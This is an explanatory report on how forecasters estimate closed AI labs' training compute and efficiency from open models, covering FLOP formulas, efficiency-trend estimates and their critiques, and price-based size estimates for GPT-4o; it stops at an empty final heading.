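# Estimating closed AI labs' training efficiency from open models

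## What does it mean to infer a closed lab's training efficiency from open models?

The amount of computing a company uses to train an AI model is a rough guide to the model's capability and cost. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep that amount secret for most of their models. Other developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, let anyone download their models and have published at least some of their training figures. Forecasters use these figures to work out how much computing the open developers needed to reach a given level of capability, and how fast that amount is falling. They then argue that closed labs are probably about as efficient.

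Anyone can download the weights, or parameters, of an *open model*, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The developer of a *closed model* withholds them. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) lists 62 notable systems up to August 2026. All 35 open systems had an estimate of training compute, but 19 of the 27 closed systems had none, including every closed release from 2026 on the list. The list is a selection, not a census, so the exact shares matter less than the pattern. Costa also warns against treating the gaps as random, because disclosure depends on who the developer is and when the model came out.

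Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 open releases and found that only two fully disclosed the compute of the final training run. Some of the others gave chip-hours or a budget without explaining the method or the stage of training. But 37 of the 41 stated how much data the model was trained on, and anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters. Those two numbers are enough for a decent estimate of that compute.

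### Two ways to count the arithmetic

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Most of it has traditionally gone into *pre-training*, in which the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. In *reinforcement learning*, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

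One way to estimate training compute starts from the model and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, explains where the 6 comes from. To predict a token, the model makes a forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). To learn from its error, it makes a backward pass, which takes about twice as many, bringing the total to about six.

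Many recent models use a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which the parameters form many sub-networks, or "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. The *active parameters* are the ones used to process a given token.

Training a hypothetical open model with 600 billion parameters, 50 billion of them active, on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³), or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 600 billion parameters in the calculation would overestimate the compute by a factor of 12. For comparison, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute with a database of more than 3,200 AI models, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

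The formula works well where it can be checked. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count. The gap comes mostly from operations that grow with the length of each text, so it would widen if developers trained mainly on very long documents. Compute for reinforcement learning is more complicated to count. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds up the compute used to generate the attempts, run a reference model over them, and update the parameters.

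Bad inputs cause larger errors than the approximation does. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, compares that model's compute with that of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. It assumes that Qwen3.5 trained on the same 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported for its predecessor, Qwen3. This is a reasonable guess because the two belong to one *model lineage*, a series of models from one developer that build on one another. The report also cautions that it counts different training stages for different models.

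The other way to estimate training compute starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

*Utilization* is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database, gives 30–50% as typical of large runs; Erben and colleagues give 20–60%. Many open developers report the chip time they used in *GPU-hours*. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. OpenAI wrote that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days on a single Nvidia V100. Epoch AI multiplies that time by the V100's peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and an assumed utilization of 30% to get 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

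The two methods usually agree, and according to Erben and colleagues they differ by at most a factor of two. For a closed model, analysts often know neither the parameter count nor the number of training tokens, so they rely on press reports about the chips. Epoch AI labels its estimates by how certain they are. A "Confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value 90% of the time. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 relies on secondhand reporting and is labeled "Speculative", which means it should be within a factor of 31 at the same rate.

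To get from compute to dollars, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, run the hardware formula backwards and multiply by a rental price:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Suppose the invented model trained on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about that of Nvidia's H100, at 40% utilization. Its 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 4.2 million GPU-hours, or 17 days on 10,000 chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost a little over $8 million. Denain and Wu used 15–35% utilization and $1.50–3.00 per GPU-hour to estimate the cost of pre-training two Chinese companies' models. With those ranges, the same run would cost between $7 million and $33 million. A dollar estimate therefore depends on two guesses that the FLOP estimate doesn't, utilization and the hourly price.

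### The final run and everything before it

All of the above concerns the *final training run*, meaning the run or runs that directly produce the released model. Before it starts, a lab tests ideas at small scale, rehearses parts of the big run, abandons some attempts and uses existing models to generate training data. *Total research compute* includes all of that work and the final runs, but not the compute used to serve users. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up roughly a tenth of OpenAI's total research compute in 2024.

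Much confusion about AI costs comes from comparing one company's final training run with another company's research budget. Even within one company, the two can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI argues in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Over the same period, OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion a year.

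Official definitions of training compute are different again. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers of the largest models to count the compute used to generate any non-public synthetic data, even data they discarded, but not the compute used for exploratory research. "Training compute" in a regulatory filing may therefore be larger than the compute for the final training run and much smaller than total research compute.

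### Efficiency, and why it multiplies

*Training efficiency* is the capability a model reaches for a given amount of training compute. Capability here usually means scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, or a composite score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks.

The *efficiency multiplier* between two training methods is how many times less compute the better one needs to reach the same capability. Suppose a model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and a new method matches it with 2 × 10²⁴. The new method's multiplier is 3. Such gains can come from better algorithms or better data. *Effective compute* is training compute times the multiplier gained since some reference date, which is the compute that the methods of that date would have needed to reach the same capability.

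Suppose that in one year a lab doubles its number of chips, switches to chips 1.5 times as fast and trains for a third longer. Its training compute grows by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 4/3 = 4. If its methods also become 3 times as efficient, its effective compute grows by a factor of 12. If both rates hold for a second year, effective compute grows by a factor of 144 over the two years, while training compute alone grows by a factor of 16.

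Anson Ho's best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter essay, is that training efficiency improves about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. With the rest of the forecast held fixed, the lower end multiplies effective compute by 4 over two years and the upper end by 2,500. The growth of frontier training compute is known much more precisely. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Most of the uncertainty in a forecast of effective compute therefore comes from training efficiency, which closed labs don't disclose and researchers hope to infer from open models.

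A multiplier can also change with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained models of different designs at several sizes. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Real training runs are many millions of times larger, so a multiplier from small experiments may not hold for them.

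Developers also train "inefficiently" for good reasons. For any amount of training compute, the *compute-optimal* split between model size and data is the one that gives the lowest prediction error. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer *overtraining*, which means training a smaller model on more data than is compute-optimal so that it is cheaper to run. *ÜberWeb* (2026), which applies the 6 × parameters × tokens formula to a dozen open models, lists 36 trillion tokens for both the 1.7-billion-parameter and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. The training compute of such models partly reflects how much the developer wanted to save on running them.

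### Trends, point estimates and bounds

Forecasters draw three different kinds of conclusion from open models, and each needs its own assumption about closed labs.

A *trend* is the rate at which efficiency changes. If the developer of the invented model matches it a year later with a third of the compute, efficiency in that lineage has improved 3× in a year. Other analysts ignore lineages and follow the *efficiency frontier*, the least training compute anyone has used to reach each level of capability by a given date. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits its trend to this frontier. Benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so measuring a long trend also requires a common scale, which Ho, Denain and colleagues built in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by stitching many tests together.

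To apply a trend from open models to closed labs, the forecaster must assume closed labs improve at a similar rate. Even fitting the trend can require a stronger assumption. Ho concedes that one of his papers treated every lab as having equally good methods at any given date, which is false. Parker Whitfill, a critic of that paper, argued that the true rate of progress might be up to nine times slower.

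A *point estimate* is a figure for one closed model. If a closed model comes out in the same month as the invented model and scores the same, the simplest estimate of its training compute is also 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's version fits a curve of score against compute for many models with known compute, does the same for many benchmarks, and uses the curves to estimate the compute that would explain the closed model's scores.

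An analyst can estimate a closed lab's compute from benchmark scores only by assuming its training efficiency. If the lab's private methods are three times as efficient as assumed, it used only 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the scores would be the same. To learn the efficiency, the analyst needs a compute figure from another source, usually the hardware.

The invented model sets a *bound*, or upper limit, on the compute needed for its level of capability, because 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP was enough on its release date. A closed lab that knew the same methods would not have needed more. It may well have used more, because it trained its own model a year earlier or made mistakes. The best-known open release to lower such a bound is DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on 2,048 chips, whereas Meta had used 16,384 for Llama 3.1 405B.

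Bounds require weaker assumptions than point estimates, but *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can make them invalid. Distillation can take very little compute: DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT model with about 3% of its training compute. If an open model scores well because it was trained on a closed model's outputs, its low training compute is not evidence that the closed lab could have trained the original model with as little.

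### Who makes the estimates, and for what

Much of this work starts from Epoch AI's database. MIRI's trend and Costa's audit both use its compute figures. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, works from the hardware side and was the source of the widely repeated report that GPT-4 trained on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Academic economists and computer scientists, such as Gundlach and colleagues, mostly study the efficiency term. Independent forecasters then combine these estimates. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, assumes 40% utilization and projects how a leading company would divide its chips among training, experiments and data generation.

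People want these estimates for different reasons. Some are forecasting when AI will reach a given capability, or how soon a smaller company or a hostile group could train models that only the richest labs can train now. Investors care about the cost of training. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) used compute estimates to put the emissions from training 5,227 popular open models at about 60,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

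The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and places extra duties on its developer. The European Commission expects developers to estimate their own compute to within 30%. For outsiders estimating a closed model's compute from limited reporting, getting within a factor of 3 is a good result.

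## How is an efficiency trend measured from a family of open models?

New models beat old ones partly because developers train them with more compute and partly because they use better methods and data. Both have changed every year, so a chart of capability over time can't separate their effects. To measure training efficiency, an analyst needs cases where compute changed but methods stayed the same.

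Meta released each generation of its open Llama models in several sizes, using much the same methods and data for every size. Each generation is a *model family*, and successive generations form a lineage. Comparing the sizes within a family shows how much capability extra compute adds. If later models have improved by more than their extra compute can explain, the rest of the improvement came from better methods and data.

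### A single scale for capability

To build the common scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted this formula to them:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the capability of the model and D is the difficulty of the benchmark. The slope α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps every score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests.

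The resulting scale sets zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09, and GPT-5 has 2.65 at its high reasoning setting. The best models gained about 0.55 a year. The fit uses neither training compute nor release dates, so it doesn't assume any trend in efficiency. But it reduces every skill to one number, and some models fit badly. For example, Anthropic's Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their capability predicts, and worse on one that involves images.

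### From a slope to a yearly saving

Ho and colleagues then relate capability to training compute, F:

C = k log F + b

The logarithm is natural. The slope k is how much capability C rises for each unit increase in log F, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. Within a family b is constant, so a plot of C against log F should be a straight line with slope k. The average k across three families, the original LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, is 0.168. Ten times as much compute therefore raises C by 0.168 × 2.30, or about 0.39, a little less than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

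Once k is known, anyone can calculate b for any model with a known capability and a known training compute, by subtracting k log F from C. Among the models that set capability records, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. To turn that rise into a saving, take two models of equal capability released a year apart:

k log F₁ + b = k log F₂ + b + Δb

F₁ ÷ F₂ = exp(Δb ÷ k)

With Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, the exponent is 1.77 and the ratio is 5.9, so the training compute needed for a given capability fell by about 6× a year. At that rate, matching the invented model from the previous section, which took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, would take about 10²⁴ FLOP a year later.

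The same figures imply that a lab with constant compute would still gain about 0.3 a year on the capability scale, a little over half of what the best models gained.

### How much rests on twelve Llama models

The slope k affects the answer twice. If k is low, compute explains less of the improvement, so Δb is higher, and the formula then divides Δb by k inside an exponential. Small differences between families therefore become very large in the result, as in these figures from Ho and colleagues (ranges are 95% confidence intervals).

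| Family used for the slope | k | Δb per year | Yearly saving, most capable models | Yearly saving, most efficient models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10×) | 8× (6–10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10×) | 4× (3–6×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50×) | 30× (20–40×) |

(The rounded inputs for Llama 3.1 would give nearer 30× than 20× in the fourth column; the paper's own result presumably comes from unrounded ones.)

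The overall range, 1× to 50×, runs from no progress to a halving of the required compute every two months. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain Llama 3.1's low slope and are suspicious of it, but they had no strong reason to leave it out. Each family has only four models, so twelve models from one company determine the slope that the method applies to every other lab.

Other analyses of the same data give yearly savings from 2.7× to 20×. Estimating k from all models with known compute, instead of only from families, raises it to 0.22 and lowers the yearly saving to 2.7×. That saving is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so k includes some of the gains from better methods. A regression of capability on both compute and release date gives 20×, but compute and date rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. Adding distilled models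 to the family method, which also brings in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, gives about 5×.

The simplest approach is to look for later models that matched an earlier one with less training compute. Ho and colleagues found gains of 2× to 400× a year this way, depending on the capability level, with a median of about 10×. A single pair of models can produce absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year.

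### The most capable models and the most efficient ones

The estimate of 6× a year is for the models that set capability records. Ho and colleagues also followed the models with the highest b at each date, meaning the ones that got the most capability out of their compute. For those, the compute saving was about 9× a year, with estimates from 3× to 40×.

Record-setting models and efficient models only partly overlap, because a company with many chips can set a record with ordinary methods, and a company with excellent methods may have too few chips to set one. The figure for record-setters is the better guide to how much of the progress at the top comes from better methods. The figure for efficient models is more useful for estimating how soon a smaller developer could train a model as good as today's best.

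The higher figure is also more prone to error, because choosing the highest b at each date favors models whose compute has been underestimated and models trained with the benchmarks in mind.

### Other data, other rates

Three other often-cited estimates each hold something different constant. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studies how well models predict text. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracks the price of running models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tracked the efficiency frontier.

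| Estimate | Data | What falls each year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Over 200 evaluations on two text collections, 2012–2023 | Pre-training compute for a given prediction error | 2.8× (halving every 8 months) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Prices of open models, April 2024 to November 2025 | Cost of running a model with a given score, after removing hardware gains | About 3× |
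| MIRI, 2025 | Models from 2023–2025 and an index of ten benchmarks | Least training compute used to reach a given score | 16× (median) or about 60× (weighted mean) |

The 2024 estimate's 95% interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pre-training, so it excludes gains from reinforcement learning and other later stages. Its model also assumes that all labs are equally good at any given date. Whitfill (2025) challenges this assumption in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointing out that labs choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. A lab with excellent methods may be able to lead with a modest training run and not scale up further. In that case, the largest runs tend to use weaker methods, extra data looks less useful than it is, and the regression attributes too much of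 the improvement to the passage of time.

Whitfill's evidence is that two estimates of the exponent relating data to prediction error disagree. Controlled experiments, which keep the methods fixed, give a value of about 0.37, while the 2024 regression gave about 0.04, roughly nine times lower. Estimating the rate of progress involves dividing by this exponent, which is where Whitfill's factor of nine comes from. At a rate nine times slower, the halving time would be six years instead of eight months.

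Whitfill calls this a first pass, and the mismatch could have other causes. The bias could also go the other way, if the labs with the most data also have the best methods. Measuring k within families, as the 2025 paper does, removes part of the problem because every model in a family shares one recipe. The later comparison of b across labs could still be biased.

In their price study, Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for them, then estimated how fast that cost fell for a given score. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost fell 5× to 10× a year. Some of that drop came from providers cutting their profit margins, so the researchers looked separately at open models. Any company can host an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it.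 After dividing out the falling price of hardware, the cost for open models fell about 3× a year.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8× for that figure on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The figure is an average, and the rate varies widely across score ranges. For all models, including closed ones, the cost fell 31× a year in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7× in the lowest.

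Some studies find much slower progress on particular tasks. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 model checkpoints to estimate the highest accuracy that developers typically reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. A boundary fitted to earlier models still described later ones on four of six benchmarks, but in mathematics the boundary kept rising. A uniform improvement of 10× a year would be hard to reconcile with the four benchmarks where the boundary did not move.

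*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that improvements shared by all developers cut compute requirements by only 7.5× over its sample period, yet the compute needed for modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000×.

### The catch-up estimate and its critics

MIRI measures what it calls "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly someone else can reach a capability with less compute after one company reaches it first. Followers have advantages the leader lacked. They know the capability is achievable, may know how to achieve it, and can train on the leader's outputs. MIRI therefore includes distilled models.

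MIRI took a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, traced the efficiency frontier for each score, and fitted a line to each frontier to get a yearly rate. The rates ranged from about 2× to about 30,000×, and the headline figures are two different averages of them.

The line with the 30,000× slope begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same threshold with far less estimated compute, though training methods had not improved by that much in a week.

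One critic concluded that the whole estimate depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which many people believe needed so much compute because their methods were poor. The critic argued that inefficient models are easy to catch up with, so the speed of doing so is a poor guide to how fast anyone could catch up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. When the estimate's author reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×.

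The critic then withdrew the claim that those models drove the result, but kept several other objections. Developers of newer models are more likely to have trained for the benchmarks. Many newer models also reason at length before answering, which shifts part of the compute from training to use.

MIRI's check against a single lineage has that problem. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, has about 3 billion active parameters. It took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train and scores higher. An 11-fold saving in that time fits the 60× trend, but the newer model needed about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one.

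Missing data on closed models also affects the result. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute. Without a good compute figure for o1, the trend line has to start from Grok 3, which makes the later models look like a bigger improvement than they were.

Despite their disagreement, the two sides made fairly similar forecasts. DeepSeek trained V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimate's author expected someone to match its score a year later with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20× less, while the critic expected 3 × 10²³, or 13× less. There is still no agreed figure. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, gives the range as 3× to 60× a year.

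### Do the estimates measure the same thing?

Halving every 8 months is 2.8× a year, the price study found about 3×, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has guessed about 4×. Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that these similar figures measure three different things, which would mean they don't independently confirm one number.

The price study is about running models, and Byrnes thinks most of its 3× comes from distillation. As the largest models improve, developers use them to train better small ones, which are cheap to run. Byrnes also thinks the 8-month figure mostly reflects one invention, the Transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with compute. Amodei's guess may include engineering work that keeps ever larger clusters busy. A forecaster would already have counted that work as growth in compute.

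Byrnes's own estimate is much lower, at less than 10× in total since 2018, or about 30% a year, for improvements to the core learning method. This excludes the Transformer itself and a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open model that costs $73 to train and matches GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. That is a 600-fold saving in seven years. Byrnes suggests it might break down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from software tuned to the hardware and 8× from better data. These factors multiply to 600, but they are guesses he chose to fit the total. Byrnes also says he has no experience training language models.

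*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the closeness of the training and price figures as real agreement and pools them into one baseline. It does not pool raw prices, which fall far faster, partly because developers can spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run.

Other readers have objected that Byrnes puts reinforcement learning and training on human feedback in a separate category, as changes that can't be expressed as efficiency. A small model trained in these ways can match a larger one that was not, which is a gain in training efficiency. Such gains matter a good deal for recent models, and the lower figures mostly leave them out.

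Anson Ho, the lead author of both the 2024 and the 2025 estimates, accepts much of the argument about the Transformer. In the Epoch AI essay that gives 10× a year as a best guess, Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs don't look that different. Ho thinks better data and scale each explain part of the gap.

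### Why gains may depend on scale

Suppose that a model's prediction error, above some floor that no model can beat, falls as a power of its training compute. If the old design has exponent p and the new one has a larger exponent q, the efficiency multiplier between them grows in proportion to

F^(1 − p/q)

With p = 0.06 and q = 0.09, the multiplier grows as the cube root of compute, so the same invention has a multiplier ten times as large in a training run a thousand times larger. Because compute was growing every year, an analyst who compares models year by year would record steady progress even if nobody discovered anything new.

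Gundlach and colleagues tested for this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models and removing one improvement at a time. The improvements made to the Transformer after 2017, such as better optimizers and ways of encoding word order, saved about the same proportion of compute at every model size they tried. The savings were also modest. Together with the switch to the Transformer, these improvements reduced compute by a factor of 7.9 at small scale, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

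By contrast, the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with compute, as described in the previous section. So did the benefit of the 2022 correction that Byrnes mentions. Developers had been following 2020 guidance, known as Kaplan scaling, which led them to devote too much of a large run's compute to model size and too little to data. This mistake made little difference at small scale, which helps explain why it lasted two years.

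When the results are extrapolated to a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, these two changes account for 88% of the improvement since 2012 on a logarithmic scale. The total improvement is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year, compared with the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only 20×, which is less than hardware improved over a similar period.

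The measured trend also depends on the baseline. For example, in a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays constant at 2× relative to an ordinary Transformer.

The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest Transformers in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Ho's essay notes that the conclusions reach about five orders of magnitude beyond the compute tested. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, offer some independent support, also from small models. The changes they expected to help at any size together saved up to 3.5× in compute. The changes they expected to help only in large runs made their smallest models worse and had roughly no net effect as the models grew. A mixture-of-experts model, for instance, uses compute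 to route tokens, and in a small model each expert may be too small to be useful.

In Ho and colleagues' formula, a method whose benefits grow with scale would raise the slope k instead of b. They had too few models at very different scales to test for that, so they assumed for their 6× estimate that the yearly saving is the same at 10²¹ FLOP as at 10²⁵. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers the extreme case where better methods help only if there is enough compute to use them. A lab that stopped adding compute would then eventually stop gaining capabilities, however good its methods became.

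If efficiency gains grow with scale, a rate measured on smaller open models would be too low for closed labs, which carry out the largest training runs. The rate would also be a poor guide to what happens if compute growth slows down.

Gundlach and colleagues' experiments didn't test the other large candidate, better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested open model designs and open datasets from 2019 to 2025 against each other. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages linked on Reddit, to much larger collections that developers filtered with trained classifiers. Better data made more difference than better model designs, although Patel and Han call it "naive" to conclude that the work on models hardly mattered.

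The distinction matters for estimates of closed labs because anyone can use published methods, while a company can keep its data private.

### What the improvements cost to find

If only large labs had enough compute to discover better methods, we could learn little about those labs from open developers. To examine how much compute such discoveries took, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training improvements that Meta used in Llama 3 or its predecessors, or that DeepSeek used in V2 or V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute for all the experiments in the original paper.

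Many of the 36 methods took little computation to develop. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 took a negligible amount because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of those nine still needed a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, a method for splitting a model across many chips, needed a cluster with a capacity of about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, equal to roughly 50 H100s.

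Excluding the negligible cases, the compute behind each improvement grew by about 2.5× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 3.4×. A researcher limited to either the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 or eight H100s could still have made about half of the 36 improvements.

These figures are lower bounds on what researchers spent. They leave out failed experiments, earlier work that a paper built on, and the later, much more expensive runs a lab uses to check that an idea still works at full size. Leaving out the full-size runs matters most if the biggest gains appear only at large scale, because a small experiment could then miss them or make a good idea look bad.

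Barnett's list gives some support for applying open trends to closed labs. Of the 17 improvements it lists for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek developed five and the other twelve came from elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could have read about all 17. But the list contains nothing that those companies discovered and kept secret, so it can't show how much further ahead they may be.

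## How is the training compute of a particular closed model estimated?

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 without disclosing its size, the amount of training data or the training compute. Forecasters can estimate the compute from four kinds of evidence: the price and speed of the service, the text the model has memorized, its benchmark scores, and the chips OpenAI could have used. Converting any of these into FLOP requires measurements from open models. Estimates for GPT-4o range from about 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and are lower still if it has a mixture-of-experts design.

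### Price, speed and a borrowed token count

The formula 6 × active parameters × training tokens uses two numbers that closed labs don't disclose. Analysts estimate the parameter count by observing the service, because a larger model needs more arithmetic and memory traffic to produce each token.

*Inference economics of language models* (2025) sets out the accounting behind such estimates:

GPU-seconds per token = seconds per token × number of GPUs ÷ number of requests processed together

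Suppose eight chips handle 64 requests together, and each user receives 100 tokens a second. Each token then takes 0.01 × 8 ÷ 64 = 0.00125 GPU-seconds, so at $3 per GPU-hour a million tokens cost about $1.04. A provider can serve tokens faster by spreading the model over more chips or handling fewer requests at a time, but both raise the cost per token. In the paper's simplified model, the fastest possible service costs only about three times as much per token as the arithmetic alone. So if two companies' prices differ by a factor of ten, speed explains only part of the gap, and the rest comes from model size, hardware or profit margin.

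Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, applied this reasoning to GPT-4o. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo produced at most about 55 tokens a second for each user, while GPT-4o produced 100 to 150. Erdil assumed GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters and modeled it and smaller versions running on Nvidia H200 chips at $3 an hour. Erdil found that a model about an eighth the size of GPT-4 could comfortably reach GPT-4o's speed at a price that left OpenAI a plausible markup. This implies about 200 billion total parameters, though Erdil warns that the figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

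The token count has to come from an open model. Llama 3.1 405B came out two months after GPT-4o, and its 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens. If GPT-4o trained on as many tokens and uses all 200 billion parameters for each one, its training compute was about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it is a mixture-of-experts model with a quarter of its parameters active, the estimate drops to 4.7 × 10²⁴. Using the 36 trillion tokens of Qwen3, a later model, raises the estimate with all parameters active to 4.3 × 10²⁵. These estimates span a factor of nine, not counting any uncertainty in the 200 billion figure.

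Open models, whose parameter counts are public, also show that price follows size only loosely. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared parameter counts with list prices for large open models. Models with similar numbers of active parameters had different prices, and many hosts charged close to the developer's official price regardless of their own costs.

Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, argues that the price of input tokens is a better guide than the price of output tokens. The cost of reading a prompt rises with active parameters, the number the compute formula needs. For large models, memory speed limits how fast chips can write output, so the cost of output depends heavily on the length of the conversation. Markup affects this estimate too. Nesov suggests that Anthropic's gross margin on Claude Opus 4.6 might be around 70%. At that margin, an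 analyst who assumed Anthropic was selling at cost would overestimate the active parameters about threefold, because the price is more than three times the cost.

Selling at a loss, newer chips or lower-precision arithmetic would instead lower the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score falls 5× to 10× a year. Part of that fall doesn't come from smaller models, so a price comparison is only safe between models on sale at the same time. Borrowing the open model's token count makes the estimate too low if the closed lab overtrained its model more than the open developer did. Erdil thinks OpenAI probably distilled GPT-4o from a larger model. The formula excludes the compute for that larger model, and Epoch AI leaves open whether such compute should count.

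### Size from memorized text

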